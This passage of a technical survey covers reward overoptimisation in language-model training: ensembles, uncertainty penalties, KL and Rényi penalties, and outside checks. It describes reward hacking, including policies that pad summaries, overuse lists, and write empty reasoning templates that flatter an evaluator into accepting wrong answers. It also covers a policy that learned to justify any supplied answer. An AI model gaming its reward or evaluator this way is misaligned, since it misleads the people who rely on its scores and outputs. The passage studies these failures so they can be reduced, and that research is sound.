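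This bound covers only the tabular case, in which nothing learned about one prompt and response carries over to similar ones. For a language model, Y² is extremely large because there are so many possible texts. Even for 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each, the theorem requires 67 members at 95% confidence, whereas Barla and colleagues found that two or three were enough in practice. Adding members would also leave each one with less data.

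The main PEPO experiments replaced the exact sampler with a faster one that takes the minimum one token at a time, which yields a different policy from the one in the theorem. PEPO also produces no single set of weights, so developers cannot easily train its output further. It remains an open problem to find a method with single-policy coverage that works for general policy classes and does not require knowing where the data came from.

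## What experiments with uncertainty penalties found

Averaging several reward models cancels some of their separate errors, so an ensemble can improve a policy even without a penalty for disagreement. A study that compares a penalised ensemble with one reward model therefore measures the combined effect of averaging and the disagreement penalty. Comparing the penalised ensemble with the plain mean of the same scores isolates the effect of the disagreement penalty. The strength of the KL penalty also matters, because a baseline trained with too little of it will overoptimise and make almost any alternative look good.

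### Five reward models in place of one

Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy from Pythia, an open family of language models. The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the better one. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained five proxy reward models that shared the same pretraining and data, including any wrong labels, and differed only in the output layer's starting weights and the order of the examples.

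For best-of-n, the researchers drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With proxies of 44 million parameters, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it, compared with the average result from using each proxy alone. These percentages depend on where the gold scale has its zero. Win rates avoid this problem and show a smaller effect. With noisy labels, the ensemble's choice beat a single proxy's choice about 58% of the time, whether it used the mean (57.8%), the minimum (58.3%) or the variance penalty (58.2%). However, the mean started to overoptimise at large n with noisy labels, and the two pessimistic rules did not.

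The penalty made more difference in PPO. The table gives win rates against single proxies of the same size, with noisy labels:

| Size of each proxy | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With the smallest proxies, nearly all of PPO's improvement came from the penalty rather than from averaging. This is likely because averaging still let the policy move towards responses that only some of the proxies overrated. When the policy trained on the ensemble's mean reward with noisy labels, the ensemble's variance rose about 2.5-fold. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, it rose by only about 20%.

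Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation in PPO but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward, and the result held when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, which restricted the policy so much that its final gold score was considerably lower. In their main comparison, they gave each method the KL weight that produced its best final gold score, so a badly chosen weight does not explain the single proxy's worse result.

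The sample answers have flaws that the gold score doesn't capture. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a PPO policy trained on one proxy named the right airport, then repeated many times that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty repeated itself less but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

The flipped labels were also easier to handle than many human errors would be, because random flips favour no particular kind of response. They make the proxies less accurate without giving them a shared bias.

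### Averaging and pessimism on human comparisons

Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human comparisons and separated the effects more clearly, because they had reward models with both different and shared pretraining. Their ensembles contained five models each. The policies were a T5 model with 770 million parameters for summaries and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for helpful conversation. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same human data, judged the results. With the largest reward models in the ensembles (3 billion parameters each), best-of-n responses beat the starting policy's responses at these rates:

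| Score used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different pretraining, median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Averaging models with different pretraining added 4.7 points for summaries and 3.7 for helpfulness. Subtracting the standard deviation reduced those gains by 0.5 and 1.9 points. The minimum did worst of the four rules here, but with reward models of 220 million parameters, it won 72.7% of comparisons on summaries, against 72.1% for the mean and 73.1% for the mean minus the standard deviation. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance is a bigger problem for these small models.

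For reinforcement learning, they trained a separate policy at each of several KL weights, five for summaries and up to seven for helpfulness. Picking the best result for each method gives every baseline a well-chosen KL penalty. The table shows these best results, as average reward from the larger T5 judge:

| Reward used in training | Summaries, 3B models | Summaries, 220M models | Helpfulness, 3B models | Helpfulness, 220M models |
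|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.73 | −0.40 | 2.32 | 1.43 |
| Same pretraining, mean | 2.36 | −0.39 | 2.56 | 1.50 |
| Different pretraining, mean | 2.37 | −0.34 | 2.65 | 1.75 |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 2.40 | −0.25 | 2.69 | 1.70 |

The ensembles beat a single reward model in every column, even after this tuning. The penalty itself added at most 0.09, and in one case it lowered the score. Different pretraining mattered less for the largest summary models than it did in best-of-n, since the two means differ by only 0.01.

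For the small summary models, much still depended on the KL penalty. At the weakest KL weight, the penalised ensemble with different pretraining ended at −0.96, the same value as at the strongest weight, which keeps the policy close to where it began. Overoptimisation at the weakest weight had therefore erased whatever the policy gained during training.

The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may share their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2 Large, which was not trained on those comparisons, to judge the policies trained with the largest reward models. It also rated ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning than the T5 judge's did. Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic than Coste and colleagues that ensembles can eliminate overoptimisation, partly because some errors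 are common to every member of an ensemble.

### Lower spread and the risk of harm

Banerjee and Gopalan had a different aim, which was to test their theorem that a variance-weighted constraint lowers the risk of ending up worse than the reference policy. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue the first two to eight tokens of film reviews with at most ten more tokens. They ran PPO four times on each of their ten reward heads, which gave 40 variance-aware policies, and trained a second set of policies with ordinary PPO. They adjusted the KL coefficients so that both sets ended about equally far from GPT-2. A public reward model with 8 billion parameters then scored every policy:

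| Policies | Mean reward | Variance across policies |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (GPT-2) | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Variance-aware | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The variance-aware policies had more similar rewards than the ordinary ones, and Banerjee and Gopalan describe them as more stable and risk-averse. But the theorem concerns the chance of falling below the reference, which depends on the mean reward as well as the spread. The variance-aware mean is only 0.03 above the reference mean, or 0.27 standard deviations, while the ordinary mean is 0.15 above it, or 0.61 standard deviations. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, about 39% of the variance-aware policies and 27% of the ordinary policies fall below the reference mean. The lower spread did not reduce this risk because the variance-aware policies had hardly improved on the reference.

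An appendix to the same paper reports a repeat with 100 policies, with the opposite result. The reference had a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.012, the variance-aware policies had a mean of 0.41 and a variance of 0.016, and the ordinary ones had a mean of 0.43 and a variance of 0.038. The same calculation puts about 2% of the variance-aware policies below the reference, compared with 8% of the ordinary ones.

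Chance cannot easily explain the change. The variance-aware mean rose by 0.19, about nine times the standard error of the difference if the runs were independent. Even the variance for the unchanged reference policy was six times as large, so something in the procedure probably differed, but the paper does not explain what. The runs also shared ten reward heads on one network, so the 40 or 100 policies are not fully independent evidence.

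Banerjee and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with 80 policies per method and counted directly how many scored below the reference. In the table, the last column recalculates the p-values from the published shares, using the one-sided test that the paper names:

| Policy | Source of reward | Ordinary, below reference | Variance-aware, below reference | Published p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
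| GPT-2 | Ten reward heads | 29% | 5% | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% | 0.028 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% | 0.000003 | 0.000004 |
| Mistral 7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% | 0.038 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% | 0.042 | 0.24 |

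The variance-aware share was lower in all seven settings, but only four differences were statistically significant. The GPT-2 experiment is the most informative because it uses learned reward models and a separate judge. Its average reward was also similar for the two methods (0.34 and 0.31), so the lower risk did not come with a much lower mean.

The other six settings used simulated uncertainty. A language model gave each response a range of scores between 1 and 100, training used a random reward from that range, and the evaluation treated the midpoint as the true reward. The errors therefore averaged zero and had a known variance, as the theorem assumes. These runs show that the method can handle the noise it was designed for, but they don't test whether real reward models make such errors. In one Mistral setting, nearly half of the policies from each method scored below the reference,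 so training achieved very little.

A stronger overall constraint may explain part of the effect. The paper's pseudocode multiplies the logarithm of the probability ratio by σ² in the variance-aware method and by 1 in the ordinary one. A range 20 points wide has a variance of about 33, so the variance-aware policies may have stayed closer to the reference. When the researchers narrowed the allowed scores from 1–100 to 1–10, the ratio of the ordinary policies' variance to that of the variance-aware policies fell from 4.5 to 1.8. The theory predicts this drop because the values of σ² become more alike, but a weaker overall constraint would also produce it.

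### Adapters that learn to differ

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, tested a LoRA ensemble with five sets of weights. To keep the sets from becoming too similar, they stacked the sets' matrices and added a training term that favored a large nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. This sum tends to be larger when the sets point in different directions than when they repeat one another. On human comparisons of helpfulness, a reward model based on Llama 2 7B was 68.5% accurate with full fine-tuning, 71.0% with ordinary LoRA ensembles and 72.0% with the added term.

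The added term's more relevant benefit was that uncertainty kept rising gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point. With ordinary LoRA ensembles, uncertainty rose quickly at first and then did little to distinguish good responses from those of an overoptimised policy.

For summarisation, the researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy against reward models of about 350 million parameters. A 6-billion-parameter gold model provided the labels and was used to evaluate the results. Over four random seeds, training on the ensemble's mean reward led to clear overoptimisation, and subtracting the standard deviation from the mean removed it. The penalised policy got lower scores from its own reward model but higher gold scores. Both versions used the same ensemble, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty.

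On conversation tasks, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the full method also scored higher than one trained with standard RLHF. That difference combines the effects of the ensemble, the LoRA training and the penalty. The scores came from a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which was smaller than the one being tested but trained on more data. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can reduce the reward too much for good responses that are only slightly unfamiliar.

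### AdvPO and the value of reference answers

Of these studies, only the test of AdvPO, which penalises the policy's average movement in uncertain directions, used human judges. Zhang and colleagues first compared AdvPO with ordinary PPO in the gold-model setup they had used to check their uncertainty estimate, without a KL penalty. Ordinary PPO overoptimised on conversations and summaries, while AdvPO kept the gold reward high and stayed closer to the starting policy.

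They then trained on human comparisons with a KL weight of 0.05 and compared answers to 200 conversation prompts and 100 posts. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and three people decided by majority whenever its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses, with ties making up the rest:

| Opponent | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31% to 20% | 75% to 18% |
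| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% to 25% | 55% to 39% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |
| Penalty on each response, same uncertainty estimate | 36% to 24.5% | 67% to 30% |
| Penalty on each response, three 3B reward models | 43% to 30.5% | 77% to 20% |
| Penalty on each response, five LoRA sets | 65.5% to 19% | 84% to 16% |

On summaries, AdvPO led ordinary PPO by 57 points, but by only 16 when PPO also used reference answers, so much of the advantage came from the reference answers. It is not obvious why they helped, because subtracting the reward of a fixed reference answer does not change which policy is best under PPO's objective. The subtraction may help by making the training signal less noisy.

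PPO with reference answers is the fairest comparison for AdvPO, since the two differ only in how they treat uncertainty. AdvPO leads on both conversations and summaries, but a sign test excluding ties gives p-values of about 0.07 and 0.12 respectively, so neither lead is clearly more than chance. AdvPO has a larger advantage over penalising each response for uncertainty, which fits the researchers' argument that such a penalty is too pessimistic.

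The choice of checkpoints also put PPO at a disadvantage. The researchers kept the PPO checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, as scored by the same reward model that PPO was exploiting. For AdvPO, they also avoided checkpoints where uncertainty kept rising. Applying that check to PPO would have shown how much of AdvPO's advantage came from better checkpoint selection.

### PURM and the timing of the decline

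Sun and colleagues tested PURM, their reward model that predicts a mean and a spread, in longer runs. They split four public preference datasets in half, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on one half, and trained a separate reward model on the other half to serve as the judge. The policy was Qwen2.5 3B. After the first 100 steps, they subtracted a multiple of PURM's overlap-based uncertainty from each reward.

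With the standard reward model, the judge's score began to fall after about 1,500 steps. An ensemble of five standard models delayed the fall slightly. PURM reached the highest peak and delayed the fall until about step 3,000, but did not prevent it. A penalty that only slowed learning would also delay the fall, though that would not explain the higher peak. The judge was trained on the same four datasets as the reward models, so it would probably miss any bias that affected both halves of the data.

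### Baselines, judges, size and cost

The experiments differ in how far they answer the obvious objections:

| Study | KL penalty in the baseline | Judge | Largest models | What the uncertainty estimate requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Tuned for each method | 7B reward model | 1.4B policy, 1.3B reward models | Five reward models |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Five to seven weights tried | Larger T5 reward model and PaLM 2 | Small PaLM 2 policy, 3B reward models | Five reward models, ideally with separate pretraining |
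| Banerjee and Gopalan | Set to match divergence | 8B reward model | GPT-2 policy, 2B reward model | Ten heads on one network |
| Zhai and colleagues | No tuning reported | 6B and 3B reward models | 7B policy and reward model | Five LoRA sets and a singular value calculation in training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed at 0 or 0.05 | 13B reward model, then GPT-4 and people | 7B policy and reward model | One matrix calculation |
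| Sun and colleagues | No tuning in the main comparison | Reward model trained on held-out data | 3B policy, 8B reward model | One extra output |

The two studies that tuned the KL penalty most carefully both found that ensembles improve on a single reward model, but their results differ on how much pessimism adds to averaging. Pessimism helped most in PPO with noisy labels, and hardly at all when strong reward models with different pretraining were trained on human comparisons. The policies had at most about 7 billion parameters, except for the PaLM 2 model, whose size Google has not published. These experiments did not test whether the gains carry over to much larger models.

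Cost raises a further question, because a developer who can afford five reward models could train one larger model instead. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Five reward models of 770 million parameters have 3.85 billion parameters in total, somewhat more than one model of 3 billion:

| Result | Five 770M models, different pretraining, mean | One 3B model |
|---|---|---|
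| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Helpfulness, best of 32 | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| Helpfulness, reinforcement learning | 2.29 | 2.32 |

The ensemble and the single larger model perform about equally, and the ensemble has a clear advantage only in reinforcement learning on summaries. At the next size down, one model of 770 million parameters beat the mean of five 220-million-parameter models on all four measures, although it was smaller than the five combined. An ensemble of weak reward models is therefore a poor substitute for a single better model. Uncertainty estimates that need only one network avoid this trade-off, because a developer can add them to the largest reward model available.

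## Errors that all the reward models share

Averaging reward models, or penalising their disagreement, only helps with errors on which they differ. Eisenstein and colleagues found faults in their trained policies' writing that persisted even with ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the post. Policies trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors.

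Some of these habits exaggerate a real preference. In the human comparisons, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more, and training pushed both tendencies far beyond anything in the data. The lists are harder to explain, because they were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones. Only three of the five reward models, used alone, led to lists at roughly the ensemble's rate. The researchers plotted only the ensemble's mean, so a more cautious rule, such as taking the minimum, might have produced fewer lists.

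The ensemble gave little warning because its members extrapolated in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it for inputs far from the training data. An uncertainty estimate that grows with distance from the data may not help either. Suppose a reward model gives a summary a reward equal to its extra length z, with an uncertainty of z/10. Subtracting twice the uncertainty leaves 0.8z, so the policy still gains by writing more. Neither the reward nor the uncertainty reflects the point at which extra length stops helping.

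### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much of an ensemble's error averaging can remove. In the simplest version of their model, reward model j gives a response the score

r_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the response's true quality, c is the error that all the models share and u_j is the model's individual error. Let σ² be the variance of each model's total error, and ρ the average correlation between two models' errors. The variance of the average error of J models is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

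σ² · (1/J + ((J − 1)/J) · ρ)

If the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models leaves 60% of the error variance of a single model, and averaging a hundred leaves 50.5%. Adding more models can't reduce it below 50%.

Disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, has an expected value of

σ² · ((J − 1)/J) · (1 − ρ)

The shared error c does not contribute to it, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the distances unchanged. The two expressions add up to σ², so for a given σ², one rises as the other falls. For five models with σ² = 1:

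| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

A penalty on disagreement is therefore smallest when the average is least reliable.

An ensemble of J models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ does as well as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine language models acting as judges, which made them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The answer key may be wrong on some of those 51 items. But although "contradiction" was the correct label for 16.5% of the items, wrongly choosing it accounted for 51% of the errors on those that all nine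 missed.

Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models, built on three families of base model, were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. But they measured error against another reward model, and any mistake by that model counts as an error by all four at once, so the true figure could be higher.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose that every reward model in an ensemble gives a short answer 1 point and a long answer 3. At least three explanations fit these scores:

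| Explanation | True quality, short and long | Shared error, short and long |
|---|---|---|
| The long answer is better | 1 and 3 | 0 and 0 |
| The answers are equally good | 2 and 2 | −1 and +1 |
| The long answer is worse | 3 and 1 | −2 and +2 |

Afrin and Shihab prove that this ambiguity is general. Take any function h that assigns a number to each response and averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from the shared error:

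(q + h) + (c − h) + u_j = q + c + u_j

Every score stays the same, and so does anything computed from the scores, including their mean, minimum, variance and percentiles. Since h can be any such function, the scores are compatible with any true ranking of the responses. Adding more reward models or using a better formula to combine them cannot remove this ambiguity.

Some statistical methods try to separate the shared error from quality by assuming that the error has a particular structure, such as a hidden factor that affects the judges to different degrees. Their results are only as reliable as that assumption. Without such an assumption, the information needed to separate the two has to come from outside the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists and the overlong summaries by reading the policies' output and comparing it with the human data.

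### How the loss grows with search

A developer who draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score selects partly for error. Afrin and Shihab bound the effect under the assumption that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. Let v be the variance of the ensemble's average error and z_k its error on response k. For any positive number a,

E[largest z_k] ≤ (1/a) · log Σ E[exp(a · z_k)] ≤ (log K)/a + a·v/2

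The first step works because the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of all the errors. Setting a to √(2 log K / v) makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives

E[largest z_k] ≤ √(2v · log K)

On average, the ensemble overrates the chosen response by at most this amount, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The chosen response's true quality is below that of the best available response by at most twice this amount, because the ensemble may overrate the chosen response and underrate the best one.

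With σ² = 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the bound on overrating for the best of 64 responses is 2.23 points for five reward models and 2.05 for a hundred. Drawing 140 responses instead of 64 would cancel the benefit of the extra 95 models. Actual losses can be much smaller than the bounds. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the average shortfall never exceeded 12% of its bound.

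They also tested five real reward models on school mathematics problems, using 32 attempts per problem from a weak language model. About 37% of the 120 test problems had at least one correct attempt, but choosing the attempt with the highest mean score across the ensemble gave a correct one on only 10%. None of the other rules they tried, including the minimum and an uncertainty penalty, did measurably better or worse than the mean.

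Like the independent noise in Gao and colleagues' account, a normally distributed shared error that is unrelated to quality shrinks the gains from search but does not reverse them. Such an error can make the chosen response worse than the best one available, but something else must explain why quality eventually falls. The bounds also assume that errors on new responses behave like those already measured, which may not hold once reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes.

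### What a larger ensemble converges to

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an ensemble gains reward models from independent runs of the same training procedure, the true quality of a policy trained on the ensemble's mean approaches that of a policy trained on r̄. Here r̄ is the average reward function over all the runs that the procedure could produce. If r̄ equals the true reward, the policy trained on it is the best available under the KL penalty. But if every run overrates lists, r̄ does too, and adding models brings the policy closer to one that overuses lists.

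The proof first shows that two similar reward functions lead to optimal policies of similar true quality. The difference is at most a constant times the product of the standard deviation of the true reward and the typical difference between the two reward functions on the reference policy's responses. The mean of n independent runs typically differs from r̄ by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the difference in quality shrinks at least that fast as n grows.

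However, the constant can be as large as exp(2m/β)/β, where m is the largest absolute reward and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. For m = 3, this is about 400 at β = 1 and about 10²⁷ at β = 0.1. When the penalty is weak, the theorem still identifies the eventual outcome but gives no practical guide to how many models it takes to get close. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

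In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) show a weakness shared by models from different developers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator, either another language model or the policy itself, would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the policy evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training on the true answers. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

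Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the policy and models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The policy had learned to produce templates of empty reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly. The researchers attribute the original collapse to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with any suggestion in a question.

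Averaging logarithms is already a fairly pessimistic rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. The fourth evaluator could therefore have stopped the exploit if it had firmly rejected the solutions. A KL penalty might have delayed the collapse, but the paper's training loss doesn't include one.

### When a KL penalty fails

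A KL penalty does not depend on disagreement between reward models, so it could help against errors they all share. However, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely when some errors are extreme.

Their result concerns heavy-tailed scores, for which the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, but produces responses that score above t with probability 10/t. Those responses add at least about 10 points to the average score, whatever the value of t. The KL divergence depends on how rare they were under the reference policy:

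| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL if the old share was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if the old share was exp(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points with almost no KL divergence by producing responses with more extreme scores, but less often. Nearly all of its other responses stay the same, so if true quality is light-tailed, average true quality hardly changes and the extra score comes from error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed score, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

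The theorem does not show that training finds such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing. They are more concerned about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. Under that constraint, a policy can raise its score by making rare errors more extreme, and they expect true quality to end up close to where it started.

The result also holds without the KL penalty. A developer could keep only responses that score above a threshold, then keep raising it. If errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, average quality eventually returns to that of the reference policy, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. If independent errors have sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

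Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores looked roughly normal in two of three tests, but the third, which used the larger model to score random token strings, was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because random samples rarely include the most extreme responses and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

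### Light-tailed errors that still do harm

If real errors are light-tailed, heavy tails do not explain the declines in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the declines occur because error and quality are not independent. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of quality. True quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise, so the scores are accurate for very good and very bad responses but unreliable for mediocre ones.

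Responses with scores above 0 have an average quality of 0.56. Raising the threshold to 1 increases the average to 0.74, but raising it to 4 reduces the average to 0.32, because most scores that high belong to mediocre responses with large positive errors. As the threshold rises further, average quality slowly approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. Their point still holds, because independent errors of this kind would let average quality grow without limit.

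This example produces the familiar rise and fall without heavy tails or any average bias. If all members of an ensemble share these errors, their scores also agree on the overrated responses. A shared error can merely waste effort or make the policy worse, depending on which responses it affects, and the ensemble's scores do not contain that information.

### Stronger penalties and bounded rewards

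Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence:

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_π[(π/π₀)^(α − 1)]

As α approaches 1, this divergence becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2, it is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient C(π) described earlier, so it heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses. In the heavy-tailed example above, the α = 2 divergence rises from 9.2 at a threshold of 100 to 18.4 at a threshold of a million, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

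They prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the average score when the score's tail falls roughly like exp(−t^θ), for any positive θ. For best-of-n, the bound grows like (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 10 responses to 1,000 multiplies this expression by about 1.7 when θ = 2, as in a normal distribution, and by 9 when the tail is heavy, with θ = 0.5.

One experiment raised an ordinary reward model's scores to powers of up to 10, keeping the sign, to give them heavy tails. According to a separate reward model, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with a KL penalty first improved and then collapsed, while policies trained with Rényi penalties generally improved and then levelled off. But the penalty coefficient was 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence with α above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi penalties were stronger as well as different in form. A larger KL coefficient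 might have prevented some of the collapse. The theorem also limits only the learned reward, so it does not ensure that the remaining increase in that reward reflects better quality.

A simpler precaution is to cap the reward or squeeze it into a fixed range, which makes heavy tails impossible. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce a new error. For example, a capped reward would penalize a stock-trading system equally for all huge losses, whatever their size. A cap also doesn't correct moderate errors. If every reward model scores lists 1 point too high and the cap is 10, most lists keep that advantage.

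### More varied reward models

Reward models that differ more should share fewer errors. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of reward models with different pretraining gave better results, but training against those same ensembles still produced the lists and overlong summaries. Their reward models all shared the same web corpus, network design and set of comparisons.

Combining reward models built on different base models would add variety. Christian and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma reward models lean towards different values, so members of a mixed ensemble would disagree where those of a Llama-only ensemble might not. But averaging their scores gives a compromise between the two sets of values, which may not match what people want. Using different base models also cannot correct errors in the preference data. If the labelers favored long responses too much, every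 reward model that accurately fits their labels will too, whatever its pretraining.

Reward models from different developers may not make independent errors either. Rentschler and Roberts used four evaluators from four developers, yet most of them accepted the same empty reasoning. Researchers have to measure how much the errors overlap, using a standard from outside the ensemble.

### What outside checks add

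An outside check is evidence about quality that does not come from the reward models, such as an exact answer or a rating from a person. Checks also have errors, which can distort the measurement of a shared error. Suppose z is the ensemble's average error on a response, and a check gives the true quality plus an independent error η₁. The gap between the ensemble's score and the check is then z − η₁. The variance of this gap is the variance of z plus the variance of η₁, so noise in the check looks the same as an error shared by all the reward models.

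A second check with an independent error η₂ solves this problem:

Cov(z − η₁, z − η₂) = Var(z)

The other terms vanish because z, η₁ and η₂ are independent. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab where the true variance was 0.625, one check with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two such checks gave 0.623.

Real checks are rarely this independent. If both checks share the reward models' bias, that bias cancels in both gaps and the estimate is too low. Two reward models that Afrin and Shihab held out as checks had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

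Sampling error is another obstacle. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee that uses two checks to set an upper limit on the loss from search, and tested it on mathematics problems with exact answers as one of the checks. With 80 pairs of responses, the typical estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. The resulting limits were no tighter than those implied by the range of the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs.

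### Automatic checkers

A small number of checked answers can still make a large difference to training. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their experiment with the policy as its own evaluator, but gave the evaluator the correct answers to some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable during long training when the evaluator had answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%.

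The known answers may anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. The form of the reward may also contribute, because an evaluator given the correct answer can assign "Yes" a probability close to zero for a wrong solution, and the logarithm turns this into a very large penalty. The result comes from one policy model and one kind of problem with short numerical answers, so the same percentages may not work elsewhere.

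An automatic checker also can score only what it measures. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the policy's prompt during training and used an exact check to reward it for giving that answer. At test time, they put a random answer in the prompt instead. The policy tended to argue for the random answer, because it had learned to justify the supplied answer instead of solving the problem. When the reward came instead from a model that judged whether the reasoning led logically from the question to the answer, the policy reached over 80% accuracy on the same test.

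An exact checker cannot rank a model's attempts when they all fail. Afrin and Shihab tried to use programming tests as a standard, but none of the programs their 1.5-billion-parameter language model wrote passed. No exact checker exists for tone, tact or the usefulness of advice.

### Fresh human labels

Human comparisons of the current policy's responses can cover those qualities. They also address the shared extrapolation that produced the overlong summaries. If people compare a very long summary with one of moderate length, a new reward model can learn that extra length eventually stops helping.

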